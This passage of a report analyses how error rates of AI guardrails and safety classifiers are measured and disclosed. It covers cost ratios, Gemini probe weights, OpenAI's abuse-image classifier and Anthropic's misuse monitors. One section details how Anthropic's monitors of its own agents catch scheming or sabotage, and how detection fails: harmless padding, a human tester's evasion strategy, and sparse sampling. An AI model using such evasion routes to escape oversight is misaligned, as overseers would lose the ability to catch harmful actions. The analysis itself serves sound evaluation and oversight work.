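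The distribution is so wide that this peak does little to make it suitable for rare attacks. Only about 1.7% of its weight falls on cost ratios above 118, compared with 0.02% for Beta(2,2), and nearly half falls on ratios below 2, where the service would do better to flag nothing. An operator who cares about high ratios would have to supply their own weights. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) also weakens the criticism of AUROC by showing that, under a different assumption about how users set thresholds, AUROC corresponds to an average cost with uniform weights on cost ratios.

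*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes averaging only over a range the user considers plausible. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 to 10,000 false alarms could compare classifiers over that range. For guardrails, this seems more useful than averaging over a standard distribution.

Medical researchers use net benefit, which counts in cases found instead of costs. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it in a way that, in the terms used here, amounts to

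net benefit = base rate × recall − (1 − base rate) × FPR / *r*

In one example, a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This is a threshold probability of 10%, so missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Among 100 men, 10 have such a cancer. A test with 40% recall and a 10% FPR finds 4 of them and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. Those 9 biopsies offset one cancer found, so the net benefit is 3 cancers per 100 men. Biopsying everyone would have a net benefit of zero.

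At a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented service's loose threshold has a net benefit equal to catching 800 attacks a day with no false alarms, compared with 50 for the strict threshold. At a ratio of 100, the loose threshold's net benefit is −100, which is worse than having no guardrail. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of ratios, and the choice of range can determine which threshold looks better. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, uses threshold probabilities from 5% to 50%, or cost ratios from 19 down to 1. The loose threshold would have a negative net benefit over that whole range.

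### The weights behind Gemini's misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues give an unusually open account of how a developer weighted errors. They set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 5 for miss rates, 2 for false positive rates on hard-benign security questions, and 50 for false positive rates on ordinary benign prompts. They explain that they wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts but could accept occasionally flagging a security question.

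An appendix gives results for an earlier version, in which miss rates had a weight of 1. These are the error rates on test data for the probe design that they selected for further experiments:

| Error | Weights 5, 2, 50 | Weights 1, 2, 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| False alarms, hard-benign short prompts | 6.71% | 2.01% |
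| False alarms, hard-benign conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses, long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |
| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 0.88% |

Every miss rate is higher in the second column, but the weighted error is three times lower because misses have less weight there. Weighted errors can be compared only when they use the same weights.

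The weights apply to error rates, so working out how many false alarms they treat as equivalent to one miss requires a base rate. The validation data had one set of ordinary benign prompts and one set of attacks, so a point of FPR counted ten times as much as a point of miss rate. At a base rate of 1 attack in 10,000 requests, a point of FPR is 9,999 times as many requests as a point of miss rate, so the weights treat one miss as equivalent to about 1,000 false alarms (9,999 / 10). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about 100. Kramár and colleagues don't state a base rate, so readers can't tell what the figure is for Gemini.

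The earlier weights imply a ratio of about 200 at the invented service's base rate. On short prompts, the service would catch about 81 more attacks a day with the later weights, but it would also raise about 49,000 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the earlier version had extremely high miss rates, and they don't mention an estimate of harm. They had also tried hard limits on the FPR, but found the sudden jumps in the results confusing.

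The number of data sets matters as well. The test data had five sets of attacks and two of ordinary benign prompts, so if each set counts once, misses have a total weight of 25 and ordinary false alarms 100. The ratio of weights falls from ten to four, and the implied cost of a miss rises from 1,000 false alarms to 2,500. Adding another set of attacks would raise it again, although nobody's view of the harm had changed. (Applying the stated weights once to each of the nine test sets gives an error of 4.2% for the selected probe, not 2.64%, so some sets must have counted differently.)

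The weight of 2 applies to the FPR on security questions, so how much each false alarm counts depends on how common those questions are. If they are 1% of benign traffic, one point of FPR on them is far fewer requests than one point on ordinary prompts. Each false alarm on a security question then counts about four times as much as an ordinary one, rather than a twenty-fifth as much, as the weight might suggest. It counts less only if security questions exceed about 4% of benign traffic. The weight did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data contained no hard-benign prompts.

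Changing the weights changes how the classifiers rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest test error of 16 methods under the later weights but ranked eighth of 15 under the earlier ones. A plain attention probe ranked third under the earlier weights, even though it missed 92% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. The earlier weights penalized misses so lightly that the probe's very low FPRs outweighed them.

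Kramár and colleagues used a third set of weights when they searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and selection. The search minimized the largest of several weighted error rates instead of their average, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false alarms and 4 on misses. This improves whichever weighted error rate is currently highest, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed cost ratio.

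### Harms of different sizes

A single cost ratio gives every missed attack the same weight. Suppose that 10 of the invented service's 1,000 daily attacks are severe, each as bad as 10,000 false alarms, and the other 990 are each as bad as 10. If the 100 attacks missed at the loose threshold are a representative sample, together they are as bad as about 11,000 false alarms. If they include all 10 severe attacks, they are as bad as about 101,000, though recall is 90% in both cases.

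Elkan's framework allows costs to differ from case to case. In the credit card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of it if it approves a legitimate one. If it refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it wasn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A guardrail could likewise use a lower threshold for requests about biological weapons than for requests to write spam. This works only if the classifier can recognize the type of harm, and each type needs its own test data and base rate.

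The formula also assumes that catching an attack prevents the harm, which isn't true of an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds.

The objection that catastrophic harms cannot sensibly be given a numerical weight is harder to answer. Nobody can say with confidence how many wrongly blocked chemistry questions are as bad as one successful request for help with a nerve agent. Vickers and colleagues reply to a related worry, that the threshold probability may be unknown, by pointing out that nobody can act on a model's predictions without one. Guardrails also need a threshold. Any threshold implies a range of cost ratios, even if nobody has thought about it, and calculating that range at least lets people object to it.

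A rough estimate of the ratio can be good enough. If the operator sets the threshold for a ratio of 1,000 and the true ratio is 100 or 10,000, the expected cost is about double the lowest possible. An operator who can't estimate the ratio to within a factor of 1,000 gets little help from the formula, and might do better to set a maximum miss rate for the worst harms and accept the false alarms that come with it.

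Weighting errors by their cost can also make no difference because no score falls between the weighted threshold and the default one. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed published defences and found none that sets its threshold according to harm. They set thresholds for their own document filter by Elkan's formula, using cost ratios from 1 to 20. In 12 of 26 test conditions, the formula gave the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5. Five of those used a ratio of 1, for which the formula also gives 0.5, and in the other seven no score fell between the two thresholds. The formula helped when the scores were more spread out. In one test on legal documents, it reduced the expected harm per 1,000 queries from 4,195 to 2,585.

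### A fixed review budget

Kumar and Sahaym's cost model also allows sending an item to a person for review. Suppose the reviewer is always right and a review costs *a* times as much as a false block. Review then costs less than passing the item if *p* is above *a* / *r*, and less than blocking it if *p* is below 1 − *a*. With *a* at 0.1 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the model sends every item with *p* between 0.01% and 90% to review. On the invented service, the average request has a 0.01% chance of being an attack, so reviewers would get every request in that range that is more suspicious than average, and no team could keep up.

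When review capacity is the limit, the operator can skip the cost ratio and review the *K* highest-scoring requests, where *K* is the number the team can handle. If the scores rank requests by their probability of being an attack, this catches as many attacks as that capacity allows. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* shows that, with *K* fixed, net benefit ranks classifiers in the same order as precision or recall among the top *K*. A developer can therefore choose the best classifier for a review team without setting a cost ratio.

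With one minute per review and eight-hour shifts, ten reviewers can examine 4,800 requests a day. On the same normal distributions, they would see about 410 of the 1,000 attacks. Twenty reviewers would see about 530, so the second ten would examine about 40 requests for each additional attack. Whether to hire them depends on whether a missed attack is worse than 40 wasted reviews, so an operator with a review budget still needs a cost ratio to decide how many reviewers to hire. An operator who believes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms but pays for ten reviewers is acting as if it were only as bad as about 27.

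Like a fixed flag rate, a fixed budget catches a smaller share of attacks as they become more common. If attacks rose to 10,000 a day, the same ten reviewers would see about 29% of them, down from 41%. An attacker could cause a similar drop by sending several thousand harmless requests that score highly. The operator could protect the queue by limiting how many places one account can take, or by automatically blocking the highest-scoring requests, though automatic blocking would stop some harmless requests without human review.

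## What developers publish about classifiers in use

An operator can measure its own traffic, but customers and outside researchers depend on what the developer publishes. To judge a guardrail, they need five facts: the FPR (or a threshold they can convert into one), the recall, the base rate, a description of the test data, and who or what decided which items were attacks. Recent disclosures cover different parts of this list, so two figures that look alike can measure different things.

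### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

The measures in OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*, include a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The older method, hash matching, compares each image with digital fingerprints of known material, so it can't find new images. The classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

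OpenAI (2026) released the classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST has an interest here, because OpenAI connected the classifier to Coop, ROOST's free review software, at launch.

OpenAI reports offline and online evaluations separately. An offline evaluation uses a labelled test set, so the tester can count misses. The labels here are unusually good. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI could train and test on restricted material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting hotline. That material includes only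 abuse that somebody found, so recall may be lower on material that nobody has found yet.

An online evaluation uses real traffic. OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool had flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse:

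| | Old tool | New classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images found | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 800 | 320 |
| Precision | 20% | 38% |

The number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls by 48%, so precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92. This matches OpenAI's "about twice as likely" and holds whatever the old precision was. Because the new classifier finds as many abusive images with fewer flags, the whole drop in flags is a drop in false alarms. At least 48% of the old tool's flags were therefore false alarms, which means its precision was at most 52%, and the new classifier cut false alarms by at least 48%.

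None of this gives the recall. Each tool found about 200 abusive images in the example, so the recall of both would be about 80% if the uploads contained 250 such images and about 10% if they contained 2,000. The comparison shows only that their recalls are about equal. To measure recall on live traffic, reviewers have to check the images that neither tool flagged, which for this material means looking through a great many private images to find very few cases of abuse.

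The overlap between the two tools would give a rough estimate of the total without further review. If 150 of the 200 images each tool found were the same, and each tool's chance of finding an image didn't depend on whether the other had found it, the total would be about 200 × 200 / 150, or 267. But two classifiers for the same job probably miss many of the same images, which would make the true total higher and recall lower than estimated.

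OpenAI also explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, as ROOST notes. By the odds formula, a classifier with 88% recall and an FPR of 0.1% (an invented rate) would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half abusive images, but 8% if one upload in 10,000 showed abuse. A customer who planned a review team around the 99.9% figure would have far too few reviewers.

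The card has a section on how OpenAI selected the version to launch. Any such choice includes deciding how to use a better ranking. In the published comparison, the new classifier finds about as many abusive images as the old tool with fewer flags, which saves reviewers time and spares them some distressing work. With a lower threshold, it could have flagged as many images as the old tool and would probably have found more abuse. A customer with spare reviewers might prefer that option.

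Newsroom America lists figures that three early customers supplied. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

The 72% is a precision for only the highest scores on fal's traffic. The one in four is the share of flagged cases that led to a ban, so it depends on invideo AI's rules as well as on the classifier, and some flags that didn't lead to a ban may still have been correct. SafetyKit's 90% is a recall for a single type of image. Because the 72% and 25% measure different things, they don't show that the classifier works better at fal than at invideo AI. Even if both were precisions measured the same way, their odds would differ by a factor of about eight, which a difference in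 base rates alone could produce.

### One threshold and several groups of children

The card's most troubling result is a difference in recall between racial groups. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%). Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set resembles real life, systems that use the classifier protect Black children less.

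A single overall recall would hide this difference. Suppose recall is 88% for images not tagged as Black. Overall recall is then 85% if images tagged as Black make up 10% of the test set, and 77% if they make up 40%. A developer could raise overall recall by eight points just by changing the mix of images in the test set.

A single threshold can produce a different operating point for each group. Lowering it for all images would help the children whose images score low, but it would also cause more false alarms. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads and the present FPR is 0.1%, raising recall for images tagged as Black from 61.3% to 84.5% would require a threshold with an FPR of about 0.9%, or nine times as many false alarms. A separate threshold for one group would limit the increase, but the operator would have to guess the race of the child in each image before scoring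 it.

A lower threshold is the right remedy only if harmless images of Black children also score lower than other harmless images. In that case, scores are lower across the whole group, and a group-specific threshold would fix most of the problem. If the harmless images score the same as the rest, the classifier is worse at distinguishing abuse from harmless images of these children, and only better training would help. Recall alone can't distinguish the two cases, so readers also need each group's FPR.

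Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the tags use US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance, though appearance is what an image classifier responds to. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards and nobody can tell whether their products do better. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST. According to ROOST, OpenAI also acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children and says that it hasn't tested the classifier on video.

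### Anthropic's self-assessment monitor

Anthropic's main recent disclosure starts from a fixed false positive rate (FPR). *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has helped the company find misuse since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful and in what way, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused the request. It also gives a short reason for the verdict.

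The method needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and has to produce only a few more words. It adds less than 2% to the computing required, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, whereas some separate safety models take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Readers therefore have the FPR, the source of the labels and the recall measured against those labels. Recall was lower for the less serious conversations. If a fifth of the conversations flagged by the stronger classifier were high-priority, self-assessment flagged 74% of the rest, and if half were, it flagged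 62%.

The labels come from a stronger classifier, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier. It can differ from the share of real misuse that the monitor catches. One reason is that the stronger classifier also raises false alarms. Suppose it ran on the invented service with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. It would flag 900 attacks and about 10,000 benign requests. A monitor that reproduced 78% of those flags would leave out about 2,400 of them, so it could catch all 900 of those attacks or none.

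That extreme case is unlikely for Claude. "Potentially harmful" conversations are surely more common than one in 10,000, which makes the stronger classifier's flags more reliable. The 94% figure for high-priority conversations also suggests that the monitor's rate of agreement is highest for the most important conversations.

The other reason is that the stronger classifier misses some attacks, and these don't count as misses for the monitor. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 70% of attacks with no false alarms, and the monitor also flags 78% of those it catches. The monitor then catches 55% of all attacks if it finds none of the 30% that the stronger classifier misses, and 85% if it finds all of them.

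Training pushes the result toward the lower end. According to 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments for the first stage of training, and in the second stage Claude was rewarded partly for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. A monitor trained this way is likely to inherit Mythos Preview's blind spots, and the test can't reveal any that the classifier being tested shares.

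Some evidence suggests that the monitor does more than copy the stronger classifier's labels. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. Such conversations would count as false alarms in a test against the stronger classifier's labels. They would hardly affect the measured FPR, though, because even a hundred of them would be a tiny fraction of 100,000 false alarms. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing category barely fell. Fraud recall stayed between 80% and just over 90%.

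Agreement with a stronger classifier answers some questions well. An operator who can't afford to run the stronger classifier on every conversation learns how many of its flags a cheap substitute would preserve. Comparisons between models also work, as long as the labels stay the same. Across four model sizes, recall at an FPR of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. (The 96% and the 78% can't both describe the same model on the same test, so neither should stand in for the other.)

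Recall on recorded conversations is a poor guide to how well the monitor would work as a filter. If attackers didn't react, blocking 78% of their attempts would cut a success rate of 79% to about 17%. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, the success rate fell only to 54%. A blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try again. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor silently, groups the flags by customer each night, and sends its safety team the accounts that collect several high-priority flags in a day.

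Grouping flags by account makes a classifier with a 1% FPR more useful. At the invented service's base rate, 78% recall and a 1% FPR give a precision of less than 1%, so a single flag is weak evidence, but several flags on one small account are much stronger evidence. A large business customer with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags a day. Even if only one in a hundred of those got a high priority, the account would have a high-priority flag most days, so the number of flags that triggers a review has to grow with the customer's traffic.

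Grouping also changes how to interpret a count of attacks. In one investigation, Anthropic used the monitor to find a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. An estimate of the base rate would have depended considerably on whether the sample included that customer's traffic.

### Monitors of Anthropic's own use of AI

Anthropic also watches its own employees' AI agents, in case a model deliberately does harm. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is unusually informative about these monitors, because it puts the share of test attacks flagged next to the share of real internal traffic flagged. These are some of the results for the monitor that reads both prompts and replies, before and after Anthropic added a second monitor for the model's written reasoning:

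| Material | Flagged, before | Flagged, after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, successful side tasks | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Best attack strategy a human tester found | about 0% | about 0% |
| Monitored internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

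(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.)

The last row gives the share of internal traffic flagged, which many disclosures leave out. Real misbehaviour is presumably rare, so nearly all of these flags are false alarms and the FPR is close to 0.3% before the change and 1% after it. Detection rose in three of the six rows above and fell slightly in two, while the share of internal traffic flagged roughly tripled. The change may not explain all of that increase, because the two columns also cover different periods of internal use.

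The test material varies widely in difficulty, so an average detection rate over it would mean little. Surrounding an attack with harmless text cut detection from 87% to 32%, although Anthropic considers this test less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times over one long transcript. The best human strategy, from a tester at the evaluation organisation METR, got past the monitor almost every time. The true positive rate depends on which attack the model chooses, and Anthropic judges that it is probably high in general but could be very low if the model knew certain strategies.

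Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of the first stage's flags, which would leave about 0.05% of monitored traffic. Further summarizing reduces that to around 30 summaries a week for a researcher. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a staged attack into a day of traffic, and it surfaced four. With only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the second stage's filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall. The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher.

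An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers a later version of the system. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the results as showing that the second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold but loses most of the true positives in two of the tests. If the second stage keeps 40% of the true positives, it would still multiply the odds that a flag is right by 74, and precision would look excellent. But overall recall would be at most 40%, no matter how good the first stage was.

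Recall also applies only to traffic that the monitor reads. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes one monitor that reads all replies with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another reads 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. A monitor with 90% recall that reads 0.2% of the traffic flags 0.18% of the harmful actions in it. At that rate, an agent would have to take about 385 harmful actions to have a 50% chance of being flagged at least once.

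This weakens an argument in the earlier risk report, at least for thinly sampled traffic. Anthropic reasoned that a model that attacked once would probably attack several times, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. If the monitor covers all traffic, a second attack raises the chance of detection from 90% to as much as 99%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it raises that chance from 0.18% to 0.36%.

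Coverage can also fall to zero without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors who give feedback on its models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of their flags, so the usual sign of trouble, a drop in the flag rate, didn't appear. Anthropic later ran a prompted classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, it flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. If the prompted classifier had low recall, however, it could have missed misuse in the other transcripts.

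### Other measures in place of recall

Anthropic measures how well its Constitutional Classifiers, the jailbreak defence that runs on customers' traffic, detect attacks by how much effort it takes to break through. The original version mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions. The newer version refuses 0.05% of live traffic, which puts an upper bound on its false positive rate. Instead of recall, Anthropic reports that paid testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries.

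The testers' result has an advantage over recall because people who adapt to each failure resemble real attackers more than a fixed list of prompts does, but it depends on the testers' skill. The 95% interval for the newer system runs from 0.1 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries. For the older system, with 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, it runs from 1.0 to 3.2. The intervals overlap, so the newer system's apparent advantage could be due to chance. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with sensitive details removed, makes a fuller case for the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse.

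OpenAI has published some scores that don't correspond to a single operating point. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, its open safety classifier, OpenAI gives the larger version's F1 as 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets. An F1 score sets a floor on recall, because precision can't exceed 100%:

lowest possible recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 score of 82.9% requires recall of at least 71%, and a score of 79.3% requires at least 66%. In both cases, recall could also be close to 100% if precision were lower. Without knowing the proportion of harmful examples in the test, the reader can infer almost nothing about the FPR. The recall minimums also apply only to the data used to calculate the scores. On Harsh and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS Safeguard had a recall of 24.9%.

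OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data for an earlier version of its moderation model raised the model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This is good evidence that the extra data helped, if the test stayed the same. These scores don't help a website choose a threshold, and whether 0.551 is high depends on the share of hateful items in the test.

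When a service combines several classifiers, their separate scores don't describe what users experience. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes one monitor that checks the text and images going into the image generator and another that checks the finished picture. Either one can block the request. If each had an FPR of 1% and a recall of 80%, together they would block between 1% and 2% of harmless requests and catch between 80% and 100% of violations, depending on how often they made the same mistakes.

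Of these figures, Meta's for PromptGuard, a recall of 71% at an FPR of 1%, is in the most useful form. But to choose between it and Jacob and colleagues' 12.8%, a customer would need to know which test was more like its own traffic, so developers who state the FPR still need to describe their test data.

### A survey of 21 published evaluations

Academic evaluations often leave out the FPR. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against false documents planted in a collection. Twelve gave no FPR at the operating point the defence uses, and only one gave a ranking measure such as AUROC.

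The count of twelve involves some judgment. Eight evaluations clearly report the FPR and ten clearly don't. Of the other three, one reports a partial measure, one states only the FPR that its threshold was meant to give, and one tests a defence that doesn't detect individual documents. The survey covers only research papers on one kind of attack, so it can't show how often the makers of commercial guardrails omit the FPR.

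The descriptions of the test data were also incomplete. For six of the 21, Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether the planted documents contained the user's question word for word, which would make them much easier to detect.

An evaluation without an FPR typically reports how often the attack still succeeds once the defence is in place. A filter that threw away every document would do perfectly on that measure. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt several of the defences and measured how many genuine documents each one discarded, on average over four collections:

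| Defence | Intended FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |
| RAGDefender | none stated | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none stated | 24.4% |
| Contradiction check | none stated | 42.0% |

The perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable, and the contradiction check removes documents that disagree with the others. These are rebuilt versions tested on new collections, so the original systems may behave differently. DRS discarded ten times as many genuine documents as its threshold was supposed to allow, so an intended rate can't replace a measured one. Two of the three defences with no intended rate discarded far more genuine documents than DRS did, and the contradiction check discarded more than 40% of them.

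## What a report should state, and the case for withholding thresholds

Researchers who publish defences and companies that sell guardrails mostly decide for themselves which error rates to report. Several written norms call for fuller reporting, but all are voluntary except the European Union's Digital Services Act, which is law. A useful test of each norm is whether a developer who followed it would have to reveal that the invented service's strict threshold misses 95% of attacks.

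### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. The record should give any decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them. In a digital version, a slider would ideally let readers see the results at other thresholds. For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend listing four error rates, with an explanation of which ones the developers gave priority. These are the four rates for the strict threshold:

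| Error rate | Real traffic | Balanced test |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Miss rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of flagged items that are benign | 67% | 0.02% |
| Share of passed items that are attacks | 0.0095% | 49% |

A complete model card would expose the problem, but a developer who published only the false positive rate and the share of passed items that are attacks, both measured on real traffic, would seem to have an almost perfect guardrail. The error rates among flagged and among passed items also change with the proportion of attacks in the test set. Readers therefore need this base rate, which Mitchell and colleagues do not include in their suggested entries.

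Model cards are not binding. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they doubt that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. Of their two example cards, the one for a smile detector gives all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and notes that they all fall between 4% and 14%. The other, for a classifier of toxic comments, is much closer to a guardrail. It gives a version of AUROC for comments that mention different groups of people but no threshold, so a developer who copied it would reveal nothing about the strict threshold.

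A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still includes an entry for the threshold and any evidence behind the choice.

### Norms for other kinds of test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard with 28 criteria for reports on benchmark tests of whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. These tests measure the main model, not the classifiers that screen its traffic. Under one criterion, a report should state which safety measures were active during testing. A developer could satisfy it by stating that the guardrail was on, without disclosing the strict threshold.

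STREAM also uses "threshold" differently, to mean the test score that would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. Its rule for reporting that score would still suit guardrails well. For full credit, developers have to say whether they set the score before or after running the test. If operators did the same for a classifier's threshold, readers would know whether the test results could have influenced the choice. McCaslin and colleagues also require all the information to be in one document, which would stop a developer from publishing recall in one place and the FPR at a different threshold in another.

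Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is also non-binding advice, based on the company's own experience. It describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. At the strict threshold, the invented service's guardrail does the right thing with 99.99% of requests, which is its accuracy. Because attacks are rare, that figure mostly reflects benign requests, so anyone applying the advice to a classifier has to count attacks and benign requests separately.

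Reporting standards are stricter in medicine. Mitchell and colleagues compare their cards to TRIPOD, a medical reporting statement, and McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the guidelines for clinical trials, as a precedent. The closest medical equivalent of a guardrail test is a study of a diagnostic test. Under the 2015 STARD checklist for such studies, researchers should define the cutoff for a positive result, justify it, and say whether they chose it in advance. They should also report estimates of accuracy, such as sensitivity (the medical term for recall), with confidence intervals. A guardrail study that met these requirements would show the 5% recall. STARD isn't law, but many medical journals ask authors to follow it, which gives researchers a reason to comply that guardrail developers lack.

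### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, including social networks, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Most small companies are exempt. According to the European Commission, intermediaries covered by the requirement have had to publish reports at least once a year since February 2024. The largest platforms report every six months and break the figures down by language.

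The Act doesn't define "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that platforms could choose whichever measure made them look best. They illustrated this with a ten-keyword filter, which they ran on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only about a third of the toxic comments. Wei and colleagues argued, partly on legal grounds, that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. Wrongful removals interfere with free expression, while missed hate speech leaves people exposed to discrimination, and the law has to balance the two. A platform strikes that balance when it sets its threshold, and publishing precision and recall would show the result.

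The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires much of what a report should state. Under its templates, which became mandatory in July 2025, companies report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each moderation system, and explain how they calculated them. They must also give a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that goes to illegal or prohibited content, which is a kind of base rate. But the templates list the false positive rate only as an optional example, and they let companies describe their systems' settings in words alone.

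On this template, the strict threshold would have an accuracy of 99.99%, a precision of 33% and a recall of 5%, so a company that had to fill it in would reveal the low recall. However, the law may not apply to a company that screens prompts to its own chatbot, because such a company may not count as an intermediary. The template also has a field for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally, because the classifier's misses are not among the items it removed. A company that looked only at removed items could report a recall of 100%.

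Companies also have some say in what counts as an error. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that users don't get overturned. If the invented service did this at the strict threshold, and 6 of the 100 people it wrongly blocked got their blocks overturned, it would report that 144 of its 150 blocks, or 96%, were correct.

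Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating successful complaints as a minimum instead. If a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, at least 4.7% were wrong, however few of the affected users complained. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken its promise, unless more than 36% of those reversals did not correct real errors. The Act doesn't require platforms to promise an error rate, so outsiders have no target to compare the minimum with. The method would also do little to expose the strict threshold. Six successful complaints show only that at least 4% of blocks were wrong, and people whose jailbreaks succeed have no reason to report them.

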